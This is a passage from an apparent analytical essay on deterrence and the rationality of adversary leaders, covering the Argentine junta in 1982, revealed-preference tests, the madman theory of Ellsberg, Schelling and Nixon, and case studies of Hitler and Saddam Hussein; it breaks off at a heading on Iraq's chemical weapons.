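### Bueno de Mesquita's single leader

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita recognised in *The War Trap* (1981) that a coalition of people with consistent preferences might have no consistent ordering, so he assumed that a single dominant leader makes the final decision on war. This leader goes to war only if he expects the gains to exceed the losses. He need not control everything his government does, as long as no war begins without his approval.

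The assumption makes the theory much easier to test, because researchers need only one set of utilities for each state. But Bueno de Mesquita estimated those utilities largely from how similar states' alliances were, and this measure, like Quackenbush's, may not reflect a single ruler's peculiar goals.

A dominant leader may also need supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman later compared two theories and found that the one that added domestic political constraints on leaders fitted history better. The finding weakens the assumption that leaders think only about foreign rivals. A theory can still treat the government as a single leader, because a president's own ordering can reflect his fear of losing office.

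A more basic objection is that some governments have no such leader. Moneta (1984), in *The Malvinas Conflict*, applied Graham Allison and Morton Halperin's work on bureaucratic politics to Argentina's military regime. He found no unitary actor, only several people pursuing different ideas of national security, their own interests and those of their organisations. He described the regime's decision-making as a "shared veto". Even a leader who can veto a war may be unable to end one, and so may fit the assumption when war begins but not afterwards.

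### One ruler or several

The assumption that a government has one preference ordering fits personalist dictatorships best, because one person dominates them and few institutions can restrain him. A planner who wants to deter such a state has only one ordering to learn. But even a ruler with well-ordered preferences may badly misjudge the chance of punishment. McDermott (2023), in *Why Is Vladimir Putin So Difficult to Deter?*, argues that personalist rulers prefer loyal advisers to competent ones because they often fear a coup more than a foreign attack. Their advisers then tell them what they want to hear.

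Such a ruler may also care little about punishments that fall on his population, so McDermott recommends offering him status and personal safety. She mentions Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia, who found refuge in Zimbabwe. But he fled after losing power, so his case is weak evidence about whether an offer of refuge would restrain a ruler still in power.

Having more people who can check the leader does not always make a government more peaceful. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start conflicts. She argued that insiders in some of them can hold a leader to account, but that what they demand depends on who they are. Civilian insiders tend to be more sceptical of force than the officers who sustain a junta. She found civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies.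 Officers may be more likely to take power in countries that already have territorial disputes, which could explain part of the difference between civilian and military regimes.

### Argentina in 1982

When Argentina seized the disputed Falkland Islands from Britain on 2 April 1982, a junta of three commanders ruled the country. General Leopoldo Galtieri led the army and was also president, Admiral Jorge Anaya led the navy, and Lieutenant General Basilio Lami Dozo led the air force.

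The regime's rules required the officers to be unanimous on "fundamental" questions, as Novaro (2026) explains in *Una dictadura sin dictadores*, a review of a new archival study by Alejandro Bonvecchi and Emilia Simison. The study found that the officers followed these rules even in crises, including when they decided to invade. Novaro accepts this but thinks the study overstates how solid the regime's factions were, since few had lasting leaders and officers changed sides from one issue to the next. He argues that the officers could unite only around war.

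Argentina's military rulers had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978. According to Novaro, the junta and senior commanders had agreed to the war, and some units were already moving, when President Jorge Videla broke the rules and brought in the Vatican and the United States to stop it. Videla could not prevent the war on his own, so he does not fit the assumption in *The War Trap* that a single leader controls the decision to fight.

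Control of the agenda mattered a good deal in 1982. *The Year of the Malvinas* describes how, a few days after Galtieri became president in December 1981, Anaya quietly told a vice-admiral to plan an occupation of the Falklands. Lami Dozo later ordered an investigation into how long his two colleagues had been discussing the islands. It traced their talks back to April 1981, according to La Nación.

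*Meeting of the Military Committee* (1982), the minutes of Argentina's Military Committee, records the order to invade, given on 26 March. The committee told the foreign minister to delay answering a British proposal for as long as possible and to offer nothing when he did. It also barred civilian officials from studying what the government should do next until the operation was over. These instructions kept concessions off the agenda and excluded some of the people most likely to suggest them.

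The minutes also correct two accounts of the decision. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, speculated in a memoir excerpted by Time that the air force, and perhaps the army, may not have known what was happening until it was too late. The committee's members attended the meeting, however, and the committee could still call off the invasion until the evening of 31 March. Moneta thought a strike on 30 March did much to make the junta invade immediately. The invasion order came four days before the strike, so the strike could at most have discouraged the committee from cancelling it.

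Under the unanimity rule, Britain could have prevented the invasion by frightening one commander into using his veto. But Moneta quotes Galtieri as saying afterwards that he had thought a British military response "hardly possible". The commanders also shared a motive. Moneta observes that those most active in the operation were deeply implicated in killings and disappearances, and feared trials if civilians took over. A shared wish to recover the islands and a shared mistake about Britain are enough to explain the invasion without any preference cycle.

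The divisions mattered more once Britain had sent a fleet and demanded that Argentina withdraw. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982) records that Haig, who was mediating, told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, on 12 April that the air force was fearful, the army moderate and the navy eager to fight. He said her pressure had worked, but the threat of force alone would not bring about a withdrawal. The junta did consider the adverse consequences, and the Argentine Military Committee's minutes for 11 April, *Military Committee Meeting*, list a blockade and European sanctions among them.

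On 17 April Haig warned all three commanders that they faced military humiliation and economic ruin. He thought the warning had worried them, with the possible exception of Anaya, "whose definition of glory has little to do with the concept of military success" (Haig 1982, *Telegram From Secretary of State Haig to the Embassy*). Two worried commanders might have been enough for a withdrawal under majority rule, but the decision had to be unanimous, so Anaya could block it.

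That may oversimplify Admiral Anaya's position. According to the American record of the same meeting, also titled *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982), Anaya repeatedly urged both sides to withdraw their forces and then talk. He said it was impossible for Argentina to withdraw under the threat of force. Lami Dozo, whom Haig considered the reasonable one, wanted any withdrawal tied to a final settlement by the end of the year. Worry did not make either man willing to leave on British terms. The approaching fleet may have made war more frightening to the others while making withdrawal harder for Anaya to accept.

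The talks then kept returning to the same points. Early on 19 April Haig complained to President Reagan of a "now familiar Argentine tactic", in which the junta overruled its negotiators when they had almost reached agreement (*Telegram From Secretary of State Haig to the Department of State*, 1982). Later that day, in another telegram to London, he wrote instead that it was not clear who was in charge and that as many as 50 people, including corps commanders, might be exercising vetoes.

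Both explanations fit what Haig saw, since a government can exaggerate its divisions to get better terms. But the junta also discussed those divisions in private. *Reunión del Comité Militar* (1982), the minutes of the Argentine Military Committee, records that on 20 April the commanders heard of unease in the armed forces about giving ground. The army's commander said he had met his generals two days earlier and told them that fighting would be hard to avoid. This does not confirm Haig's figure of 50, but it suggests that the junta did have to worry about officers outside the negotiations. Galtieri claimed the same when he told Haig, "If I lay it all on the line, I won't be here," according to *Alexander Haig*, another extract from the memoir.

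*The Origins of the South Atlantic War* offers a less chaotic interpretation, suggesting that the decision to fight was largely a clear-headed calculation, because Argentina had a reasonable chance of winning. But the commanders could have made that calculation and still disagreed about which terms to accept, so this interpretation explains why they were willing to fight better than why their offers kept changing.

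Even if Galtieri had been sober and had a transitive ordering, he would have needed the agreement of Anaya, Lami Dozo and perhaps dozens of other officers before he could bring the troops home. British ministers heard a simpler explanation on 22 April, when cabinet minutes quoted by Artepolítica described him as an alcoholic who was "apparently incapable of rational thought". Haig had also told Thatcher about his drinking.

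## How to tell a consistent adversary from an erratic or pretending one

Foreign analysts have to infer what an adversary wants from what it does, and the adversary may be trying to mislead them. Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, for example, could equally well have been the decision of a drunkard who had lost his reason or of three sober officers who expected Britain to give way.

### What a single act can show

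Suppose a ruler can attack his neighbour, blockade it or hold back, and he attacks. Leaving out ties, there are six ways to rank the three options, and two of them put attack first. With five options, 24 of the 120 possible rankings put attack first. However shocking an act is, some ranking puts it first, so no single act can show that a ruler lacks a consistent ordering. In practice, the act may not even show which outcome he prefers, because he may have misjudged what it would bring.

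An observer who compares options two at a time needs at least three choices to find a cycle in the ruler's preferences, and the ruler's beliefs and circumstances must stay the same throughout. Suppose he chooses blockade over restraint in March, restraint over attack in June, and attack over blockade in September. These choices don't establish a cycle if his neighbour's best regiments left for another war in August, because attacking was then easier in September than in June. If he had attacked first, the war could have destroyed his army or ended his rule, and the other two choices might never have arisen.

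Three choices are also weak evidence that an adversary is consistent. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would produce a cycle in only two of the eight possible patterns, and so would look consistent three times in four. With five options and all ten pairs, a coin-tosser would look consistent about 12 per cent of the time. With six options and fifteen pairs, the figure falls to about 2 per cent, but crises don't provide fifteen clean comparisons.

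### What Afriat's theorem adds

Economists have more data and a more precise test. Using revealed-preference theory, they infer people's preferences from the options those people choose over available alternatives. The theory's main test is the generalised axiom that Guzmán and colleagues applied to moral choices.

To see how the test works, suppose a government spends 100 a year on missiles and tanks. In the first year a missile costs 1 and a tank costs 2, and it buys 20 missiles and 40 tanks. In the second year the prices are swapped, and it buys 40 missiles and 20 tanks. In each year it could have bought the other year's weapons for 80. Its first choice therefore implies that it prefers the first purchase to the second, and its second choice implies the reverse, which violates the axiom.

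The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 exactly what such data can establish. Take any finite list of purchases at known prices. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, some utility function in which more is better explains all of them. If they violate it, no such function does. The proof looks for a utility U for each purchase, and a positive number λ for the value of extra money at that time, such that for every two purchases i and j

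U(j) ≤ U(i) + λ(i) × (cost of j at i's prices − cost of i at i's prices).

For the government above, this requires the utility of the second purchase to be at least 20λ below that of the first and also at least 20λ above it, with a different λ in each case, which is impossible.

Without the condition that more is better, an observer could explain any purchases by supposing that the government doesn't care what it buys. Likewise, a ruler who is indifferent among all outcomes is consistent whatever he does.

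Afriat also suggested measuring how serious the violations are by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. For the invented government, the figure is 20 per cent. When Kurtz-David and colleagues calculated this index for their 33 participants, the median was under 4 per cent and the highest was 22 per cent, compared with a median of 52 per cent for simulated random choosers.

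Afriat's result is less help with a hostile government. Many different utility functions usually fit the same consistent choices, so an analyst who has found one cannot be sure how the government would respond to a threat it has never faced. An analyst who finds a violation also cannot tell from the test what caused it. The government's preferences over weapons may have changed for a good reason, such as fearing a tank battle in the first year and a missile attack in the second. The test also requires known prices, and the "price" of an attack is the punishment the adversary expects, which outsiders can only guess.

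Finally, the theory assumes that people choose the available option they want most. A ruler who knows that foreign analysts are watching may choose partly to influence them.

### Ellsberg's two kinds of useful madness

Beres (2016), in *Israel's Nuclear Strategy*, tells Israeli planners to judge whether an enemy's irrationality is real or pretended, but does not explain how. He also thinks Israel might sometimes gain by pretending to be irrational. He quotes Moshe Dayan, a former defence minister, who said Israel must look like "a mad dog, too dangerous to bother".

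*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of one of a series of public lectures Daniel Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959, explains why a threatener might want to seem irrational. It describes a game in which a victim resists or complies, and a threatener then punishes or accepts the result. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. The threatener can make it more plausible by irrevocably committing himself to it or by staking something he will forfeit if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler really was irrational.

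Ellsberg took up the last method in a second lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness". According to McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, he identified two kinds of madness that help a blackmailer. One is unpredictability, which makes the victim think that the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". That may be enough to make the victim give in if war would be terrible, just as a small chance of angry retaliation can deter a challenger.

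The other kind is having abnormal payoffs. This blackmailer may be entirely consistent and predictable, but he is indifferent to the costs of war or thinks anything short of total victory worthless. Ellsberg argued that Hitler relied on a reputation for unpredictability when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on a reputation for abnormal payoffs when he demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938.

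Beres would call the second blackmailer irrational and might call the first mad. But both make the same threat believable, so a victim who has only heard the threat can't tell them apart, and a sane blackmailer has a reason to imitate either.

Ellsberg meant this as a warning about America's enemies. He told McManus that he had not been recommending the strategy to American leaders.

### Schelling's patients and Nixon's threat

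Schelling made a similar point in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the examples of an anarchist fanatic and patients in a mental hospital, who get their way because their threats to kill themselves are believable. Unlike Ellsberg, Schelling did not distinguish between kinds of madness. The threats would work whether the patients were unable to think about consequences or cared less about their lives than the staff did.

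The phrase "madman theory" comes from Richard Nixon, according to a 1978 account by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". His aides would "slip the word" that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to come to Paris within two days and beg for peace. The plan used both of Ellsberg's kinds of madness, since an obsession gives a leader abnormal payoffs and uncontrollable anger makes him unpredictable.

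In October 1969 Nixon secretly sent 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) recounts that he hoped Soviet leaders would think him mad enough to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* (History News Network), the historian Jeffrey Kimball concludes that the strategy did not work for Nixon in Vietnam. He also doubts that the strategists of the 1950s invented it. He traces threats of excessive force back to a Hittite king of the second millennium BC, and reports that Nixon admired Khrushchev for a rashness that "scared the hell out of people".

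### Why a sane leader may imitate a crazy one

Acharya and Grillo worked out when such an imitation is worthwhile. In their introductory example, Country A either keeps the peace or attacks Country B. If A attacks, B either surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. Payoffs like these fit their assumptions:

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
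| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks and B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| B retaliates and A accepts an armistice | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| B retaliates and A chooses total war | 0 | 0 |

If B knows that A's leader is sane, there is no war. B would retaliate if attacked, because it expects an armistice, which it slightly prefers to surrender. A's leader foresees this and prefers peace.

Suppose B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A's leader is crazy, meaning that he always attacks and always chooses total war. If sane leaders never attacked, B would conclude from an attack that the leader was crazy and would surrender, so a sane leader could gain by attacking. But if sane leaders always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack. B would still think the leader 99 per cent likely to be sane and would retaliate, so a sane leader would do better not to attack.

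The only equilibrium lies between these two. A sane leader attacks about 10 per cent of the time, and B retaliates about 91 per cent of the time. The chance of war is about 10 per cent, although the chance that the leader is crazy is only 1 per cent. About nine in ten of the wars are between two sane leaders.

The attack gives an analyst in Country B only limited evidence about A's leader, raising the probability that the leader is crazy from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Sane and crazy leaders then behave alike until the last move, when a sane leader accepts an armistice and a crazy one chooses total war. By then, B can no longer use the information.

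In this example, a sane leader gains nothing on average by imitating a crazy one. Attacking brings him 3 if B surrenders and 1.9 if it retaliates, so his expected payoff is 2, the same as from peace. But if B is more suspicious and starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that A's leader is crazy, it surrenders to any attack, so a sane leader always attacks and gets 3. Since sane and crazy leaders then both attack, B can't learn from an attack which kind it faces.

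In the full model, either leader may be crazy and the attacked country can make an offer. A sane leader may take a hard line for a second reason, to stop his opponent from gaining by pretending to be crazy. He may also stop pretending himself and keep the peace if his opponent is quite likely to be crazy. With one set of payoffs, and each leader 99 per cent likely to be sane, both leaders are sane in about three-quarters of the wars.

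The crazy type in this model always chooses the more aggressive option and has a fixed minimum it will accept in bargaining. It is therefore highly predictable and could have a transitive ordering, so it is not mad in Beres's sense. The model is better at explaining why a leader might imitate someone with abnormal payoffs than why he might act at random. It also assumes that both sides know the initial probability of craziness, which real governments estimate badly.

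### Which kind of madness helps

McManus uses two distinctions to classify leaders whom others think mad. First, an opponent may believe that the leader weighs consequences but has extreme preferences, such as indifference to casualties or an enormous attachment to one piece of land. Or the opponent may believe that he sometimes acts without weighing consequences, usually out of anger. Second, the madness may be limited to certain issues or provocations, or it may affect everything he does.

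| What opponents believe about him | Limited to some issues or provocations | General |
|---|---|---|
| He has extreme preferences | Helps him most (Hitler, 1938) | Harms him (Saddam Hussein, before 2003) |
| He sometimes acts without weighing consequences | May help him (Khrushchev, 1958–59) | Harms him (Qaddafi, 1980s) |

Her argument depends on assurances. A leader who would accept any loss for one province gives his opponent a clear choice between certain war and what appears to be lasting peace. A leader with extreme preferences about everything makes equally believable threats, but a concession only delays his next demand, so his opponent may prefer to fight before the leader grows stronger. Others have some reason not to provoke a leader who loses control only when provoked, although a determined opponent may accept the risk. If a leader might attack because of his moods alone, giving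 in offers little protection.

In each of her four cases, McManus looked at what the leader's opponents believed and how they responded:

- British officials believed that Hitler would certainly fight for the Sudetenland and hoped that he wanted nothing more, which made it easier for them to give way.
- Western officials feared that Khrushchev might react wildly if they defied his ultimatum over Berlin, and the British wanted to accommodate him, but President Eisenhower accepted the risk and stood firm.
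- Officials under George W. Bush believed that Saddam Hussein would always seek more power, so his readmission of weapons inspectors in 2002 did not reassure them.
- The Reagan administration thought that Muammar Qaddafi of Libya might lash out at any time, and it tried to remove him instead of bargaining with him.

McManus acknowledges that four cases cannot establish how often this happens. Saddam and Qaddafi were also far weaker than the United States, which made attacking them much safer than attacking Khrushchev. McManus replies that Washington attacked Iraq partly to stop Saddam from becoming stronger, so a somewhat stronger Saddam might have faced the same response.

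If she is right, a clever pretender should look obsessed with one thing and reasonable about the rest. Hitler partly did this when he assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe, but he occupied Prague in March 1939. An analyst therefore has as much reason to suspect a display of moderation as a display of rage.

### Tests of the madman theory

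To see whether a reputation for madness helps more generally, McManus measured how often news reports applied words for madness to each leader. According to the online appendix to *Crazy like a Fox?*, she adjusted the counts for the number of articles expected about that leader in a year. She then tested how this reputation related to general deterrence (whether other states started disputes with the leader's country) and crisis bargaining (whether a state that the leader had challenged resisted).

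McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) found that a reputation for madness harms general deterrence. In crises, it was sometimes harmful but could help under certain conditions. She attributes the harm to a commitment problem in which other states doubt a mad leader's promise to leave them alone. She later found an error in her measure of relative military capability, a variable in all the main regressions. Correcting it changed all their results, but she reports that most of the changes do not affect the substantive conclusions.

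It is hard to tell from such data whether the reputation caused the harm. Journalists may call a leader mad because he keeps picking fights, and picking fights leads to more disputes whatever his reputation. McManus tried to reduce this problem by comparing similar cases and studying what produces the reputations. News reports also mix together the four kinds of madness that she thinks have different effects, so a ruler with one obsession and a ruler with violent moods could get the same score.

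Survey experiments avoid the first difficulty, because the researcher decides at random which description of a leader each person reads. In five such experiments, reported in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly reduced his support at home. Losing that support may make it harder for him to carry out a threat, which could cancel the bargaining advantage. Schwartz considers his results clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier studies had found. But a person who reads about an imaginary leader risks nothing by resisting him, and cannot watch him for years as a foreign ministry would.

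The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schwartz found an advantage in bargaining, while McManus's clearest finding concerns disputes that begin before any bargaining. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a more recent talk at CEIBS, a Chinese business school, McManus writes that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong. A leader may therefore do better with a mild reputation for madness than with a strong one.

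Donald Trump's second term has revived interest in the theory. Latham (2026) describes tariffs and threats of force that come and go, and says the White House seems to see unpredictability as an asset. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* says the tariffs may have a strategic logic but predicts that the strategy will fail. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War*, the sociologist Thomas Reifer applies Ellsberg's lecture to the 2026 war with Iran and argues that both sides were trying to look irrational but neither was mad.

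These commentaries cover one presidency and don't compare it with what a steadier president would have achieved. They also show that many explanations can fit the same conduct. Reifer offers a second one, which Ellsberg drew from the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Leaders take desperate risks to avoid a loss, as gamblers do in prospect theory, and may then look mad or seem to be feigning madness.

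Trump has made it harder for himself to feign madness by talking about it. He said in 2016 that America needed unpredictability, and joked in 2018 that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong Un's problem. McManus advised him to stop, because an opponent who knows the madness is a tactic has less reason to fear it. But we can't tell from these remarks whether he was pretending, since a leader who really was erratic might also call his behaviour a strategy.

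### Signs that analysts can use

Diagnosis from a distance is a poor way to judge whether an adversary is consistent. McManus points out that two psychologists who examine the same person often disagree. American officials passed on rumours that Qaddafi had a venereal disease that caused bouts of madness, and the CIA believed, apparently wrongly, that childhood abuse had made Saddam aggressive. Even if these stories were true, they would not show how either man responded to losses.

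An analyst can learn more from how a ruler responds to a series of possible losses than from any one act. Suppose the analyst thinks a ruler equally likely to be consistent or erratic. When the losses from attacking would outweigh the gains for him, a consistent ruler holds back 95 per cent of the time and an erratic one half the time. If the ruler holds back in five such crises, the chance that he is consistent rises from 50 to 96 per cent. If he attacks in a sixth, it falls to 71 per cent. An analyst who had seen only the sixth crisis would put the chance at 9 per cent.

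This calculation assumes that the analyst knows when an attack would do a ruler more harm than good. If the analyst misjudges the ruler's goals, a consistent ruler will seem erratic. A ruler who holds back may also never have wanted to attack. And governments can interpret the same record in opposite ways. Intelligence analysts under President Clinton noted that Saddam had been deterred before and put the survival of his regime first. Officials under Bush, looking at much the same record, stressed his aggression and defiance of international constraints.

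A pretender and a ruler with an unusual but consistent goal both weigh their losses, so their responses to losses don't tell them apart either. They may differ in how much they will lose before giving up. A pretender should drop the act when he loses more by it than the concession he hopes to win is worth, while a ruler who values the goal itself may carry on. But a rich or desperate pretender can keep going for a long time, and a sincere ruler also has a limit unless his goal has lexical priority.

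Stable demands suggest that an adversary wants something in particular. A government that asks for the same province for twenty years, under various threats and offers, probably values the province. Stability over a few months is much weaker evidence, because a ruler can easily repeat a limited demand until he gets it. Chamberlain told his cabinet in March 1938 that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy of uniting Germans, and he was still describing Hitler's aims as racial that September. Changing demands can mislead in the opposite direction. Argentina's terms shifted in April 1982 at least partly because its commanders could not agree, and a government may also demand more because it thinks its position has improved.

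Meeting a leader helps less than diplomats tend to think, though repeated meetings are better than one. Chamberlain had called Hitler half mad, but came back from meeting him to report "no signs of insanity". He was right that Hitler could calculate, but that told him little about how much Hitler wanted. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, described Khrushchev as emotional, often drunk and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. By 1959, a State Department report argued that Khrushchev's changes of mood were strategic, and Nixon, then vice-president, also thought they were an act. The British ambassador in Moscow looked instead at Khrushchev's life, noting that he had a normal family and had lost a son in the war. Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, thought Khrushchev was only bluffing but warned that he might overplay his hand, which could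 still lead to war.

Private records are the best evidence of pretence, because leaders have less reason to perform for their own staff. Nixon's remark to Haldeman showed more clearly than any public threat could have that his anger was partly a plan. But private evidence can also deceive. Nixon wanted his aides to let slip that they could not restrain him, and an intelligence officer in Hanoi might have mistaken such a leak for real evidence of how he behaved in private. Leaders also mislead their own colleagues. Chamberlain probably exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win his cabinet's approval for the Munich agreement, so even accurate minutes would overstate what he believed. The most revealing records also usually reach outsiders too late to help. Haldeman published his account in 1978, three years after the Vietnam War ended.

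## How leaders called mad have responded to threats

Officials or commentators have called Hitler, Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Un, Iran's leaders and Vladimir Putin mad or irrational, yet each seems to have ignored some threats and heeded others. Private records now help to distinguish what Hitler and Saddam believed from what they pretended to believe. For the others, outsiders still rely mainly on what they say and do in public.

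| Leader | What he seems to have ranked highest | A threat that failed | A threat that may have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Conquest in the East and the destruction of the Jews | War with Britain and France if he attacked Poland | Retaliation in kind if he used gas in battle |
| Saddam Hussein | The survival of his regime | War if he stayed in Kuwait | Nuclear retaliation if he used chemical weapons |
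| Kim Jong Un | His own rule | American threats over his weapons programme | A devastating war if he attacked South Korea or the United States |
| Iran's leaders | The survival of the Islamic Republic, though some observers put ideology first | Attack if they kept enriching uranium | A wider war with the United States in June 2025 |
| Putin | His power and his place in Russian history | Sanctions if he invaded Ukraine | "Catastrophic" consequences if he used nuclear weapons |

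The last column is much less certain than the one before it, because it concerns things that did not happen.

### Hitler

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region that the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep demilitarized. He later admitted that his army could not have held its own even against the Poles. Two days after the troops moved in, the army's commander heard that the French were about to respond and asked to withdraw from the main cities. Hitler did not believe the French would act.

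Jablonsky points out that Hitler argued that the risk was negligible, not that the prize justified a great risk. His generals were looking at what the French army could do, while he was judging whether French politicians would use it. A leader who ignores a threat because he thinks it is a bluff may still respond to one he believes.

Hitler made a similar judgement about Poland in 1939, but this time he was wrong. Britain and France had promised to defend Poland, though they had little means of doing so. "The men of Munich will not take the risk," he told his commanders on 14 August, meaning the leaders who had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before. On 23 August he raged at the British ambassador and seemed impossible to reason with. His anger was at least partly an act. As soon as the ambassador had left, he slapped his thigh, laughed and predicted that Chamberlain's government would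 fall that evening.

A more believable threat might have restrained Hitler in 1939, but perhaps not for long. His highest goals were land in the East and the rule of a German "race" over other peoples, and he could hardly achieve them without a war. Historians disagree about how firmly he held to a plan. Jablonsky describes two schools of thought. One finds a consistent programme in Hitler's early writings. The other thinks his foreign policy aims were vague until 1939, and that rivalry among his officials and the need for constant success pushed the regime towards war. If the second school is right, a foreign analyst in 1936 could not have discovered Hitler's full ranking of outcomes, because Hitler had not yet settled it.

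From 1941 Germany pursued the conquest of the Soviet Union and the murder of Europe's Jews at the same time. The SS killed thousands of skilled metalworkers from Polish arms factories, and trains took people to death camps while the army was desperate for supplies. Jablonsky calls Hitler's goals irrational in the limited sense that they conflicted. But goals can conflict without forming a preference cycle. A regime that ranked the murder of Jews above military efficiency would have made the same choices, so this evidence cannot show that Hitler lacked a consistent ordering.

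Hitler's restraint with poison gas is the best evidence that the threat of retaliation could deter him. German scientists had developed Tabun, a nerve gas that penetrated every known mask, but he did not use it against Allied armies. He forbade his forces to move gas munitions beyond Germany's pre-war borders, to prevent accidental use. In the last months of the war he signed an order against blowing up gas stores during a retreat, because the Allies might mistake the explosion for an attack. Moral reluctance does not explain this restraint, because his regime gassed enormous numbers of people who could not retaliate.

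Jablonsky mentions other possible reasons for Hitler's restraint, including his experience of a gas attack in 1918 and the doubtful military value of gas. German intelligence believed the Allies led in chemical warfare, when in fact only Germany had nerve gas. If fear of retaliation did restrain Hitler, it did so partly because he overestimated the punishment.

Bad intelligence had the opposite effect in June 1941, when he underestimated the Soviet Union's strength and invaded. Within a year he said that if anyone had told him the Russians had ten thousand tanks, he would have answered, "You're completely mad!" He also said that he would not have attacked if he had known the size of the Soviet forces. Leaders often blame their failures on bad information, but this remark fits his earlier conduct. He attacked when he thought the danger was small or would grow if he waited, and in 1940 he put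 off invading England when his staff told him the danger was large.

As defeat approached, Hitler responded less and less to what Germany stood to gain or lose overall. He left grand strategy to others and concentrated on small operations, and he proudly recalled cancelling one attack because four kilometres of ground were not worth the losses. Near the end he said that if the war was lost the nation would perish too, and that it would be better for the Germans to destroy it themselves. Nobody could have deterred him at that point by threatening to destroy Germany.

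Jablonsky finds some calculation even in Hitler's refusal to surrender in his last months. Hitler hoped that new weapons would turn the war in his favor, or that Britain and the United States would fall out with the Soviet Union. In August 1944 he called it childish to expect good terms during military defeats. The Allies were also demanding unconditional surrender, which offered him nothing he wanted. This period is therefore poor evidence about how he would have responded to a threat while he still had something to gain by restraint.

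Jablonsky concludes that deterrence can work even against crazy states, because very few leaders completely stop connecting means with ends. But the punishment should be certain and should fall on something the leader values. A ruler who wants to isolate his people, for example, might welcome a threatened boycott. Jablonsky also quotes the American strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that subordinates would probably step in if a leader's irrationality became bizarre enough. Hitler's career gives little support to this view, since German officers were conspiring against him in the late 1930s but his successes abroad weakened their resolve.

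### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

Iraq seized Kuwait in less than 48 hours in August 1990. Jablonsky, who used Saddam Hussein as a modern example of a crazy state's leader, reported that some analysts thought Saddam doubled his bets when he got into trouble. Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 only partly support this view.

*Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter that draws on these records, concludes that Saddam's main concern was keeping his regime in power. In 1990 he thought the regime was in danger. After eight years of war with Iran, Iraq owed its neighbours at least $80 billion, and low oil prices were cutting its income. Saddam and his colleagues believed that Washington was using Kuwait to ruin them. He compared Iraq to an army that has reached a minefield and will be destroyed by enemy artillery if it stops. He later told American interrogators that he had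 invaded to "defend by attacking".

The United States had made no specific threat to protect Kuwait. Some accounts blame its ambassador, April Glaspie, for leading Saddam to think on 25 July that Washington would not mind an invasion. But Iraqi military intelligence reported the same day that the Americans would intervene if Kuwait faced a serious threat. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, said in 1996 that it was "nonsense to think that the Americans would not attack us". Aziz had reason to make the decision look deliberate, but Saddam also told Yemen's president soon after the invasion that he had taken American air and naval strikes into account.

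If so, Saddam expected to suffer for invading and thought that holding back would be worse. He also underestimated how much he would suffer. In The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, a summary of a 2010 discussion among three scholars, the historian Amatzia Baram says that Saddam was confident he could fight the United States to a standstill and obtain a favourable ceasefire. When an aide suggested that killing 5,000 Americans would bring victory, Saddam corrected the figure to 500.

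The way Saddam governed made such errors likely. Kevin Woods, another of the three, says that Saddam wanted raw information from his intelligence services and analyzed it himself. His advisers avoided giving him bad news. Jablonsky retells a story about a 1982 cabinet meeting in which the health minister suggested that Saddam step down temporarily to help end the war with Iran. Saddam calmly invited him into another room, there was a shot, and Saddam came back alone. Whether or not the story is true, a minister who believed it would have been reluctant to warn Saddam about Kuwait.

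After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States had to make it withdraw. Strategists call this compellence, which means making an adversary undo something it has already done, and it is harder than deterrence. The United Nations authorised force if Iraq did not leave by 15 January 1991. The day before the deadline, Saddam told Yemeni officials, "We have no guarantees if we withdraw." He thought the Americans would go on threatening him whatever he did, so their threat gave him little reason to comply.

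A month of bombing changed Saddam's position. On 15 February Iraq offered to withdraw on conditions that Washington found unacceptable. A week later, Aziz agreed in Moscow to an immediate and unconditional withdrawal, and on 23 February Saddam told his lieutenants that it was better to pull the troops out than to let the enemy force them out. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, he now feared losing the army that protected him from rebels and neighbours. He also worried less about how a retreat would look at home, because he had held out for weeks.

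President George H. W. Bush did not accept the Moscow terms. He gave Iraq 48 hours to leave Kuwait, which would have forced it to abandon about half its tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery there. Bush did not want Saddam to escape with his army intact, and the burning of Kuwait's oil wells had convinced him that the offer was dishonest. Saddam rejected the ultimatum, and the coalition attacked on the ground. Saddam may have been only playing for time with the Moscow offer. But if he meant it, he put his regime first throughout. In January he thought that leaving Kuwait would endanger the regime, and by late February he thought that staying would.

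### Iraq's unused chemical weapons

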